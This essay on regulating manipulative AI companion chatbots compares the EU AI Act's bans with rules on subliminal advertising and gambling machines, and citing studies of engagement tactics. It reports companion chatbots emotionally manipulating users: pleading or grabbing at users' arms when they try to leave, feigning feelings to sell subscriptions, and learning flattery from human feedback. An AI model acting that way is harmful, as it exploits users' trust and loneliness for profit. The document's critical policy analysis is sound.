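European law banned subliminal techniques in television advertising in 1989. The ban is now in Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which also covers on-demand services. Like the American notice, it doesn't require proof that a technique has an effect or causes harm. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) explains that the EU's rules on AI build on this ban. Regulators still use the example of text flashed too quickly for a viewer to register.

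### What the experiments found

By the late 1980s Americans could buy cassettes of music or ocean sounds with supposedly inaudible messages underneath. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested some of them in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991). They recruited 237 adults who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem, measured both, and gave each person a commercial tape to use for a month. Some of the memory tapes carried self-esteem labels and vice versa, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which. A month later, neither kind of tape had produced its advertised effect. Scores on both measures had risen a little whichever tape people had used, and more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in the way the label promised.

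This is strong evidence against the tapes, but it does not show that unnoticed messages can never work. Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus found one that did in *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies* (2006). While Dutch students did a visual task on a computer, the screen repeatedly showed either "Lipton Ice" or a meaningless string of letters for 23 milliseconds at a time. The students then chose between Lipton Ice and a brand of mineral water. In the first experiment, with 61 students, the hidden brand name made thirsty people more likely to choose the iced tea and had little effect on the rest. The second, with 105 students, found the same pattern after the researchers made half of them thirsty with a salty sweet.

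Later work narrowed the finding. In *The Workings and Limits of Subliminal Advertising* (2011), Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues, including Karremans and Stroebe, reported that a hidden brand name had little effect on whether people chose a drink they already drank regularly. Laura Smarandescu and Terence Shimp (2015) found an effect on thirsty people in some conditions, but not when they put a delay between the message and the choice. An earlier meta-analysis by Charles Trappey (1996) put the average effect of subliminal advertising on consumers' choices close to zero. At best, then, an advertiser could push some thirsty people towards an unfamiliar drink that was already in front of them.

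Advertisers lost almost nothing when subliminal messages were banned, because the technique barely worked, and audiences lost nothing. Few people defended the practice, and the industry had its own reasons to be rid of it, since it made the public suspicious of ordinary adverts. Officials could also check compliance by going through a recording frame by frame. A ban on covert influence by chatbots would have none of these advantages. Conversation can clearly change minds, and many users want the warmth and memory that might be used to manipulate them.

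### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The EU applied the idea to AI anyway. Article 5 of its AI Act lists practices that the Union forbids outright, and Article 5(1)(a), the first on the list, has applied since February 2025. It prohibits selling or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
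2. **Material distortion:** their objective or effect is to change people's behaviour substantially.
3. **Impaired decision:** they do so by appreciably reducing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. **Significant harm:** the result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to those people or to others.

Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) advise authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so large.

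The requirement of significant harm departs from the broadcasting rule and from the trespass view, which holds that covert influence is wrong regardless of its results. In one of the European Commission's own examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to give up smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. On the trespass view, the chatbot would still wrong any users who had not agreed to the technique, even if it helped them quit.

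However, the ban covers a broad range of techniques. The European Commission counts an influence as subliminal if people are unaware of it, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions. Taken literally, that includes most successful advertising, since few people know how a jingle works on them. A technique is manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting a bias or a psychological weakness. It is deceptive if it presents false or misleading information that deceives people and changes what they do. A chatbot that simply gets a fact wrong will usually not count as deceptive if the company has warned users about errors and taken precautions.

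The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission points out that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques get better ratings when developers train it on human feedback. Chatbot flattery often arises in that way. But the ban does not apply if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the company has taken suitable steps to prevent likely harm. A company could try to describe almost any learned habit as incidental, but this is hard to believe if the habit appears in thousands of conversations and the company has seen it there.

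A recital in the Act, which courts use to interpret the text, extends the ban to techniques that people are aware of but may still be unable to control or resist. A user might know that a companion chatbot sends sulky messages to keep them online, and stay anyway. Covering such cases fits real chatbots better than a rule about hidden messages would. It also changes the rationale from the user's inability to see the influence to their inability to resist it, which is closer to the complaint about gambling machines.

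### Where lawful persuasion begins

A rule this broad must still allow people to persuade each other. The European Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert, exploits weaknesses, and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. Under the guidelines, a shop manipulates customers if it secretly reads their emotions to offer them higher prices at a weak moment. A language course can use subliminal cues without manipulating its students if they know about the cues and have agreed to them.

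Much ordinary selling fits neither description. Suppose a political campaign's chatbot finds out that a voter is afraid of crime and gives her six facts about burglary, leaving out four that would reassure her. Nothing it said was false, and she knew whose website she was on. But the campaign did not give her a fair picture, and its interests may differ from hers.

The harm condition would probably decide her case in the campaign's favour. The Act is concerned mainly with physical, psychological and financial harm, and a vote for the wrong candidate is hard to classify as any of these. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* makes a similar point about data protection law, where profiling voters for political targeting could affect them significantly without doing them significant harm. Article 5(1)(a) therefore offers less protection against persuasive AI in politics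 than its wording about manipulation suggests.

### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) focuses on the person targeted rather than the technique used. It forbids AI systems to exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, where this materially distorts behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Regulators do not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because these groups are presumed to be already less able to protect themselves.

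Children are the clearest case. The European Commission gives the example of a system that simulates human emotions and so fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they spend using it. It also describes systems that exploit older people's reduced mental capacity to sell them unnecessary insurance, and systems that target poorer people by advertising predatory loans in low-income postcodes. Temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt can also count as vulnerabilities.

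The European Commission reasons that loneliness falls outside Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act because anyone may feel lonely, so it is not specific to a social or economic group. Exploiting loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a). The Commission's reading follows from the wording of the Act, but it means that adults who turn to a companion chatbot because they are lonely cannot rely on the easier of the two provisions unless they are old, disabled, poor or in some similar position.

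### A lonely man buys a subscription

Suppose a divorced man of 52 talks to a companion chatbot every evening on its free plan. He has told it that his children rarely call. After three months, the chatbot says it feels cut off whenever his free messages run out, it has never opened up to anyone like this, and the €60-a-month plan would let them talk all night. He subscribes, and within a year he has spent €720.

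A regulator could probably prove the technique. The chatbot's claims about its feelings are arguably deceptive, and it aimed them at the weakness he had confided. The company would answer that it told him at the start that he was talking to AI, and that he treated the rest as a kind of fiction. But the European Commission considers that such a notice does not always remove the deception. The company might add that no employee wrote those lines. That would be a good answer if the chatbot had said them only once, but not if the company had trained it to maximise subscriptions. To find out what happened, the regulator would need the training records and the logs of many other conversations.

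Material distortion is harder to show. Suppose the company finds in its own tests that 3% of users subscribe after a plain offer and 9% after a plea like this one. The plea changes what users do, but nobody can tell whether this man would have subscribed anyway. The regulator does not need to be certain about him, because the law covers likely effects as well as actual ones.

The main obstacle is proving that the man's decision was impaired. Tripled sales would not prove it, because a discount might have the same effect without damaging customers' judgement. He knew the price, knew he was dealing with software and could have cancelled. The regulator would have to show that his attachment substantially reduced his ability to weigh those facts. Authorities normally ask how a practice would affect an average member of the group it targets, but the guidelines let them consider a particular individual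 when the manipulation is personalised. This helps in principle, but the best witness is the man himself, and he may sincerely say that he wanted the subscription and is glad he bought it.

Whether the harm is significant has little to do with the sales talk. Losing €720 is probably not significant for a man on a good salary, but it may be for someone in debt. The harm can also be psychological. In the European Commission's examples, a companion app meets the condition if it makes users emotionally dependent, encourages "addiction-like behaviour" and potentially leads to suicidal behaviour. An app whose human-like design makes users more engaged, but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, falls outside the ban. The same product could match either description, depending on what happens to its users over a year.

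The harm must also result from the distorted behaviour. The company would blame the man's divorce and point out that he was unhappy before he opened the app. The guidelines excuse companies from harms caused by outside factors they could not reasonably foresee. But a company whose app asks new users about their mental health, as Replika does, would struggle to claim that it could not foresee harm.

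If he were also unemployed, the regulator might use Article 5(1)(b), which does not require proof of an impaired decision. But because the chatbot exploited his loneliness, the regulator would struggle to show that it exploited his poverty, as that provision would require.

Consumer law offers an easier route. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading or aggressive selling that is likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise would not have, and the European Commission acknowledges that the directive applies even without significant harm. The AI Act adds higher fines and covers manipulation outside commerce, but the older directive may well be more useful against an AI companion that talks a customer into a subscription.

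### Enforcement and amendment so far

No regulator appears to have fined anyone for manipulation under Article 5 in the nearly two years since the ban began to apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first enforcement test of the AI rules came in October 2026, after incidents at AI laboratories. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority cited the AI Act in May 2026 when it formally warned, but did not fine, a start-up whose software inferred workers' stress from their chat messages. That case concerned the reading of emotions at work rather than manipulation.

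Denmark has come closer. Its digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, enforces both manipulation provisions, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. In September 2026 it announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries. Telemarketing is a sensible place to start, because an AI system that sells by telephone has a script, a target and a record of its calls.

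The only amendment to Article 5 so far, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left both manipulation provisions unchanged and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A provider breaks them if it builds a system to produce such images, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector can test for this by trying to make the system produce such an image. No comparable test exists for manipulation, because the inspector would have to reproduce the user as well as the output.

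The same regulation changed who enforces the rules on chatbots. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and over those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It therefore oversees the major general assistants, while a national authority usually still oversees a small companion app that rents its model from another company. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and order companies to keep data. This last power could matter a good deal in a case like the subscription, where the evidence is old conversations and discarded sales tests.

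### Influence made of ordinary sentences

Critics can object that a ban on techniques does not suit a product that works by talking. Each sentence that the chatbot addressed to the divorced man was visible, easy to understand, and similar to things friends say to each other. The influence came from three months of such sentences, and an inspector checking the transcript line by line, as one might check a film frame by frame, could find nothing hidden.

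The EU's AI Act now covers more than subliminal messages, so an AI system can break the law with ordinary sentences. The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques used to distort behaviour. As the Future of Privacy Forum recounts, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final text also covers systems that distort behaviour without being intended to.

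This answers the objection, but the broader ban loses much of what made the old one easy to enforce. A regulator can check a recording to find out whether a broadcaster used a subliminal message. But whether a chatbot used a manipulative technique depends largely on how its words affected someone's autonomy, so the regulator has to investigate the user's mind before it can identify the technique.

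Legislators could recover some of that ease by naming particular tactics. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already blacklists certain practices as unfair in all circumstances, with no need to prove any effect on the buyer. One is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless they buy. An AI companion that says it will be left alone unless the user subscribes is using a very similar tactic, and a regulator could search the logs for that statement.

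## The case for limiting design features, as gambling machine rules do

Most governments let an adult choose to put £20 into a slot machine, but rules on gambling machines protect the later choice to stop. Suppose a player decides at eight o'clock to leave at nine and is still playing at midnight. Nobody deceived her about the odds, but the manufacturer chose the machine's speed, sounds and pattern of payouts, which may have helped keep her from leaving as planned.

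This rationale suits adults better than those for regulating children's adverts and subliminal messages, because it doesn't depend on ignorance or concealment. The lonely man who bought a €60 subscription from his AI companion knew the price and knew he was talking to software. People who want to extend gambling machine rules to chatbots would ask whether the company designed the product to hold on to him when he tried to leave. If it did, a regulator could ban the feature responsible and let him keep the chatbot.

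### How a machine keeps people playing

The anthropologist Natasha Schüll spent about fifteen years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many heavy gamblers told her they played to stay in "the zone" rather than to win. In that state they lost awareness of time, money and other people, and some found a big win irritating because it interrupted them. The designers measured success by "time on device". Schüll concentrated on people in trouble, so her book describes compulsive players better than occasional ones. Four features of the machines recur in her account and in laboratory research.

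Slot machines pay out at random, so the next spin could always win. If a machine paid on every tenth spin, players would have an obvious moment to leave, just after a payout. The psychologist B. F. Skinner showed that pigeons fed after an unpredictable number of pecks will peck fast and keep pecking long after the food stops.

Faster games give gamblers little time to reconsider between losing money and trying to win it back. Andrew Harris and Mark Griffiths reviewed 11 studies in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling on Psychological and Behavioural Factors* (2018) and found that gamblers of all kinds preferred faster games and thought them more exciting.

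In a near miss, two cherries land on the winning line and the third stops just above it. This happened by chance on mechanical machines. Since the 1980s, manufacturers have been able to make it happen more often by linking each position on the visible reel to entries in a longer list in the software. If the jackpot symbol has one entry and the blanks on either side of it have several each, the jackpot symbol rarely lands on the line but often stops next to it.

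Machines that take bets on many lines at once can produce a loss disguised as a win. If a player bets 1p on each of 20 lines and one line pays 8p, the player has lost 12p, but the machine plays a jingle and flashes the word "win".

The evidence on disguised losses is stronger. In *Losses Disguised as Wins in Modern Multi-Line Video Slot Machines* (2010), Mike Dixon and colleagues had 40 novice gamblers play a real slot machine while electrodes measured the sweat on their skin. The players reacted to disguised losses much as they did to wins, and more strongly than to ordinary losses. In *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins* (2015), Dixon's group had 157 people play 300 spins on a simulator. With the usual jingles, most players later classified disguised losses as wins, and they overestimated how often they had come out ahead. When the simulator played a negative sound after every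 loss, most classified them correctly and their estimates became accurate. The sweat measurements did not repeat the 2010 result, so there is better evidence that disguised losses affect players' beliefs than that they affect their bodies. The 2015 study also strongly supports a design rule, because changing the sound corrected the mistake while still letting people play.

The near miss is more famous, but its effect is doubtful. Jon Kassinove and Mitchell Schare (2001) gave 180 students a simulated slot machine that produced near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins and then stopped paying out. Students in the 30% group kept playing longest, and it is hard to say why 45% was less effective. A systematic review by Barton and colleagues (2017) found that near misses encouraged people to continue in some experiments but had mixed effects on their mood and their bets. *The Near-Miss Effect in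 Slot Machines* (2020), by Jeffrey Pisklak, Joshua Yong and Marcia Spetch, compared near misses with losses that looked nothing like a win, in both pigeons and people. Neither species played longer after near misses. Banning near misses because of their reputation for being addictive might therefore have achieved very little.

### What an hour of play costs

Regulators do not need to settle the psychology to limit the damage, because they can calculate what a machine takes from an average player:

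**hourly loss = stake × spins per hour × (1 − return to player)**

The return to player is the share of all stakes that a machine pays back over the long run. Losses can mount quickly even at a return of 96%, because it applies to every spin, including those that players fund with earlier winnings. At one spin every 2.5 seconds, a player makes 1,440 spins an hour. At £5 a spin, she stakes £7,200 and loses 4% of it on average, or £288. A £2 limit on each spin cuts the loss to £115.20. Slowing the game to one spin every five seconds would halve that to £57.60.

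These figures are averages at the fastest permitted pace, and one player may win £500 in an hour while another loses £900. But every term in the formula is a setting on the machine, so an official can read it, change it, and predict how the change will affect the average loss of anyone who keeps playing as before. Players can, however, respond to a lower stake by playing for longer.

### Stake and speed limits in Britain

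Britain first limited the stake. Betting shops had terminals on which a customer could bet £100 on roulette every 20 seconds. In roulette with a single zero, the house keeps on average one thirty-seventh of all stakes, so a customer betting the maximum at full pace faced an average loss of about £486 an hour. In April 2019 the government cut the maximum stake to £2, which reduced the average loss to less than £10 an hour.

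Bookmakers lost money, and William Hill announced that it would close about 700 shops. The effect on harm is harder to establish. Some customers moved to slot games, which already had a £2 limit, on the same terminals, and the pandemic closed the shops within a year, making it hard to compare harm before and after the change. Players had also adapted to an earlier, milder rule. From 2015, customers who wanted to stake more than £50 at a time had to open an account or speak to staff, and the government's evaluation found that many bet just under £50 instead, often for longer.

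In October 2021 the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, set a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin for online slots and banned automatic play and features that let players speed up a result. It also banned sounds and images that celebrate a return no bigger than the stake, which deals directly with disguised losses. In 2023 it reported that play had become less intense and that players did not appear to have raised their stakes to compensate. However, the Commission was assessing its own rules, and the assessment had no control group.

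From January 2025, each round of most online casino games other than slots had to last at least five seconds. The government then capped online slot stakes at £5 in April 2025, and at £2 for players aged 18 to 24 in May. Operators' revenue from online slots was higher in the following months than a year earlier. But most players had never staked close to £5, so the cap affects a small group who could lose a lot. Total revenue is therefore a poor measure of whether the cap helped them.

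*Structural Changes to Electronic Gaming Machines as Effective Harm Minimization Strategies* (2005) provides better evidence on which limits work. Louise Sharpe and colleagues modified real machines in Australian clubs and hotels, creating eight versions with every combination of a lower maximum bet, slower reels and restrictions on banknotes. They observed 779 people playing modified and ordinary machines. People played for less time and lost less money on machines with a one-dollar maximum bet. Slower reels and banknote restrictions made no comparable difference. This is a reason to test each feature before regulating it, since Schüll's gamblers might lead one to expect that speed mattered most.

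### Norway removes its machines

Norway went much further, banning banknote slots on gambling machines in July 2006 and removing the machines altogether in July 2007. From late 2008, the state gambling company introduced replacements that took no cash. Players had to use a personal card, which tracked their losses across all the machines and initially capped them at 400 kroner a day and 2,200 a month. The machines also enforced a break after an hour.

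Marianne Hansen and Ingeborg Rossow (2010) used school surveys of about 20,000 teenagers a year to study the ban on banknotes in slot machines. After the ban, teenagers played the machines about 20% less often, and the share with gambling problems fell by about 20%. Ingeborg Lund (2009) questioned adult machine gamblers before and after the machines disappeared. Afterwards they gambled less and had fewer problems, and few had replaced the machines with another form of gambling.

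These results are more impressive than anything from Britain, but Norway changed so much that they provide little evidence about the effect of any one feature. Lund measured the effect of having no machines, and the new machines were fewer and slower as well as limited. The gains may also have faded. University of Bergen surveys found that 0.9% of the population were problem gamblers in 2015 and 1.4% in 2019, when Norwegians could easily play on foreign websites that didn't enforce Norway's limits.

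### Messages and limits that players set themselves

Compulsory limits are unpopular with operators and many players, so regulators often settle for information and voluntary tools. In *Is "Pop-up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective?* (2014), Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths studied a real gambling website that began showing players a message when they reached 1,000 spins in a row. They compared 200,000 sessions from before the change with 200,000 from after it. Before the change, 5 of the 4,220 sessions that reached 1,000 spins ended there. Afterwards, 45 of 4,205 did. The message increased the number of sessions that ended at that point ninefold, but about 99% still continued.

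Better wording helps somewhat. When Auer and Griffiths (2015) tested a message that also told players how few people play that long, the share who stopped rose from 0.67% to 1.39%. A meta-analysis of 18 studies by Bjørseth and colleagues (2021) found moderate average effects on behaviour, larger than those on the website. But many of those studies took place in laboratories, where people have less reason to ignore a message.

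Limits that players set themselves have a similar weakness. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (2019), Ekaterina Ivanova, Kristoffer Magnusson and Per Carlbring randomly assigned 4,328 Finnish customers of a gambling website to receive a prompt to set a deposit limit or no prompt. Customers who saw the prompt were more likely to set a limit, but as a group they lost as much money as the others. People can set a limit too high to matter, or raise it when they reach it. The gambling evidence as a whole favours limits that players cannot switch off, and it favours the stake limit most.

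### When users say goodbye to a companion

A chatbot that argues when the user says goodbye is the closest thing in conversational AI to a gambling machine that works against a player's decision to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how common this is. They had an AI model pose as a user on six popular companion apps, exchange four messages with a character, and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They recorded 200 replies from each app, and two people classified them.

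On five of the apps, 37% of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon, others claimed to be hurt, and some described physically restraining the user. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies in 200 attempts. A companion app can evidently operate without these replies, so a rule against them would not abolish the product.

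To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
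|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply, and none did so because people were enjoying themselves. The promise of "one more thing" kept them by making them curious. With the other tactics, some of the extra messages came from people who were angry and wrote back to object. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and three-quarters of the participants had said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

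As in the rationale for gambling rules, people decide to stop and the product delays them without giving them anything they enjoy. But the longest average delay was less than a minute and a half. The experimenters also told participants when to say goodbye, so some may have been in no hurry to go. And anyone who hears "one more thing" will naturally wait to learn what it is. The experiment does not show that such replies add hours to a user's week, whereas a faster machine can add hundreds of pounds to a gambler's losses. But it does show that the effect doesn't require a long attachment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

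The last column of the table provides the best argument for regulation. People disliked the chatbots that begged or grabbed and said they would abandon the app, so a sensible company has its own reasons to drop both tactics. People also recognised the most effective tactic as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it made them no more inclined to quit, complain to others or hold the company liable. Market pressure will therefore tend to remove the crude tactics and leave the most effective one.

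A ban on manipulative goodbyes would also miss most conversations, because users usually leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched three collections of real chats and found goodbyes in only 12% to 23% of conversations, though the share was higher in long ones.

### Levels, currencies and card draws

Much of what keeps people on companion apps is outside the conversation. In their 2026 audit, Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, besides its miniature slot machines, lets users spend in-app currency on random draws of cards, some rarer than others. These draws offer the same kind of unpredictable reward as slot machines, so a regulator would need no new theory to deal with them.

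All five apps have their own currencies, which make it harder for users to see how much real money they are spending. These currencies also tend to leave users with a small unused balance, which gives them a reason to return. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users some of this currency for their first visit each day, and Linky and Paradot also give them some for turning on notifications. Linky then sends dozens of notifications a day, and a user who wants to stop them has to find at least four settings on two screens.

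Three of the apps, Linky, Paradot and Replika, assign levels to the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". In Paradot, users earn "relationship points". Unlike a gambler who walks away from a machine, who leaves behind only the money already lost, someone who stops using one of these apps also gives up a rank that took weeks to earn with a character they may be fond of.

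When the researchers announced that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's character asked what was making them want to cancel. HiWaifu's character was mildly reproachful but let them go. These were single messages, so they cannot show how often the apps respond this way, but they fit the results of the larger farewell study.

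The audit counted 100 cases in which an app restricted or skewed the user's choices. Just over half were lopsided displays, often a large "subscribe" button with a tiny cross for declining. An inspector could find and photograph nearly all of these features, as with the stake limit and the disguised loss. But nobody has measured how much time or money users lose to each one, the way Dixon's group and Sharpe's did for gambling machines.

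### China's two-hour reminder

China was the first large country to apply rules of this kind to companion chatbots used by adults. Its internet regulator and four other government bodies issued interim measures in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work, education and research tools, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Providers must not encourage addictive use. They must send a reminder to users who have chatted continuously for more than two hours, show a warning when they detect signs of dependence, and intervene when a user is in extreme distress.

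Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) instead describes a reminder that platforms must send every two hours to users they believe to be over-reliant or addicted. Any provider can send reminders on a timer, but this version requires providers to decide first what dependence looks like in a chat log. They also have a commercial reason not to find much of it. Without setting numerical thresholds, the measures also forbid chatbots to cater to users so excessively that they induce dependence and damage real relationships, or to manipulate users emotionally into unreasonable decisions.

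Evidence from gambling suggests that the reminder alone will do little. The pop-up after 1,000 spins stopped about one player in a hundred, and a person two hours into a conversation with a virtual girlfriend may be no easier to interrupt. A reminder still gives people who have lost track of time a moment to pause.

The companies did more than the measures required. The measures prohibited virtual partners and relatives for minors, but did not prohibit companions for adults. Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba shut the companion service in its Qianwen chatbot on the day the measures took effect, and that ByteDance discontinued the one in Doubao. Tencent had already removed its companion service from Yuanbao on 30 June. Companies with a popular general assistant may have decided that a companion feature was not worth the legal risk, though they were also under pressure over sexual content.

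It is less clear that people stopped using AI companions. ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting the data on 15 October. Other apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qianwen, and began asking for identity documents. The effect of the rules will depend on where users went and how those services treat them, as with the Norwegians who moved to foreign gambling websites.

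### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Fernandes and Palumbo observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions. The Parliament and the member states have not yet taken a position on the proposed Digital Fairness Act.

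Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. These include autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and certain interactions with AI, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). In most cases, companies would have to provide a switch to turn them off.

The proposal also makes consumer law easier to apply to free services. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". A company that manipulates someone into staying for another hour could therefore break the law even if that person buys nothing. Consumer law would then come close to adopting the rationale for gambling machine rules, but to protect people's time rather than their money.

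Other provisions cover the tactics the audits found. Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and would blacklist ten practices as always unfair, including fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Companies that price items in a virtual currency would have to show the value in real money. The Commission could extend the blacklist without new legislation and, in the largest cross-border cases, fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

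The ban on repeated attempts might cover a chatbot that keeps pleading with a departing user, but it might not cover one that pleads only once. Lawyers would also argue about whether a sentence composed by a model is part of the "interface". The Commission could remove both doubts by naming manipulative farewells in the blacklist. California's SB 1119 will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots discouraging children from taking breaks. Most of the law's duties begin in July 2027.

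The off switch is the weakest part of the proposal. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners, which made users click through endless choices and hardly changed what companies did. The Finnish deposit-limit trial also suggests that a tool people must use against their own impulses tends to help few of them. Having the features off by default would be a stronger measure than offering a switch, and adults could still turn them back on.

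The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category. It argues that no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. By contrast, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that companies whose business model depends on engagement will predictably produce designs that undermine users' autonomy, so the law should cover the full range of these designs.

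Gambling law lends some support to each side. Britain restricted £100 roulette without waiting for proof that it caused a recognised disorder, because the amount players could lose was alarming enough. But a feature can gain a reputation that experiments do not support, as the near miss did, and regulators have much less research on streaks and farewells than on slot machines. A legislator could still reasonably ban pleas that keep people from leaving a conversation before settling whether heavy use of companions amounts to addiction.

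### Why warmth has no spin speed

Design limits work best on features that a regulator can name and a company can remove without spoiling what users came for. Random card draws, paid relationship levels and pleas to stay when a user tries to leave all qualify. The "one more thing" reply is harder to regulate, because a chatbot might use it to keep a user talking or to remind her to take her tablets. A rule that banned only the first use would mean checking what the chatbot said next.

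Warmth and attentiveness are harder still to limit. A regulator writing a loss formula for companion chatbots could measure the money users spend on subscriptions and purchases, and the time they spend, as minutes per session multiplied by sessions per day. But the gambling formula has a third term, the share of each stake that the machine keeps, which turns play into loss. That share is the same for every player, and on a commercial machine it is always a loss to the player. The equivalent term for a chatbot could be a benefit or a harm. An hour with a companion may leave a widower calmer and more willing to ring his daughter, or it may replace the call. The effect can differ between two users, or change for the same user over several months.

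Without that term, a cap on hours counts all use as a loss. That may be acceptable for children, whose time adults restrict in many other ways, but it is harder to justify for a housebound 70-year-old woman who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day and says she likes it.

There is also no obvious unit in which to cap warmth. Researchers can turn it up and down within a particular model, and the amount may well matter. Rauh and colleagues cite work by Kirk and colleagues (2026), who found that users felt more distress at separation from an AI that sought a relationship more strongly. But a setting on one model has no fixed meaning on another, whereas a £2 stake is the same on every gambling machine. If a regulator capped the number of endearments per hundred messages, a company could train its chatbot to be just as affectionate without them.

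People also disagree about when warmth becomes manipulative. The auditors of the five apps had trained together and used the same written definitions, but they still disagreed on about 12% of the features they recorded in an open-ended category for new dark patterns, twice their usual rate. One of these features was a character's message thanking the user for a purchase, which some auditors considered manipulative and others considered polite.

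Most people open a companion app because it answers kindly at any hour and remembers what they said the day before. Removing the slot games, the levels and the messages that pressure users to stay would not change that. If some users become dependent, these qualities may well be the cause, but they also help the other users. A regulator who wanted to control these qualities would have to find out how the whole product affects people over months of use.

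## The case for proof of safety before sale, as drug rules do

Before selling a medicine, a drug company has to find out how it affects people over weeks or months of use. People who want the same rule for conversational AI object that companies usually launch a chatbot first, and its users then discover what is wrong with it.

Buyers can judge many products for themselves, and will soon notice if a new chair wobbles. But someone who takes a new sedative cannot tell whether it will damage her nerves, and if her fingers go numb a year later she may never suspect the pills. The maker can find out by testing the drug against a placebo in volunteers, and it stands to profit from the sale. Drug law therefore puts the burden of proof on the seller where harm is serious, delayed and invisible to the buyer. This matters most when a product's effects are unknown, because ordinary consumer law usually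 leaves such a product on sale until someone shows that it does harm, whereas drug law keeps it off the market.

### Four systems called drug regulation

A legislator who promises to regulate chatbots "like drugs" could mean at least four different things.

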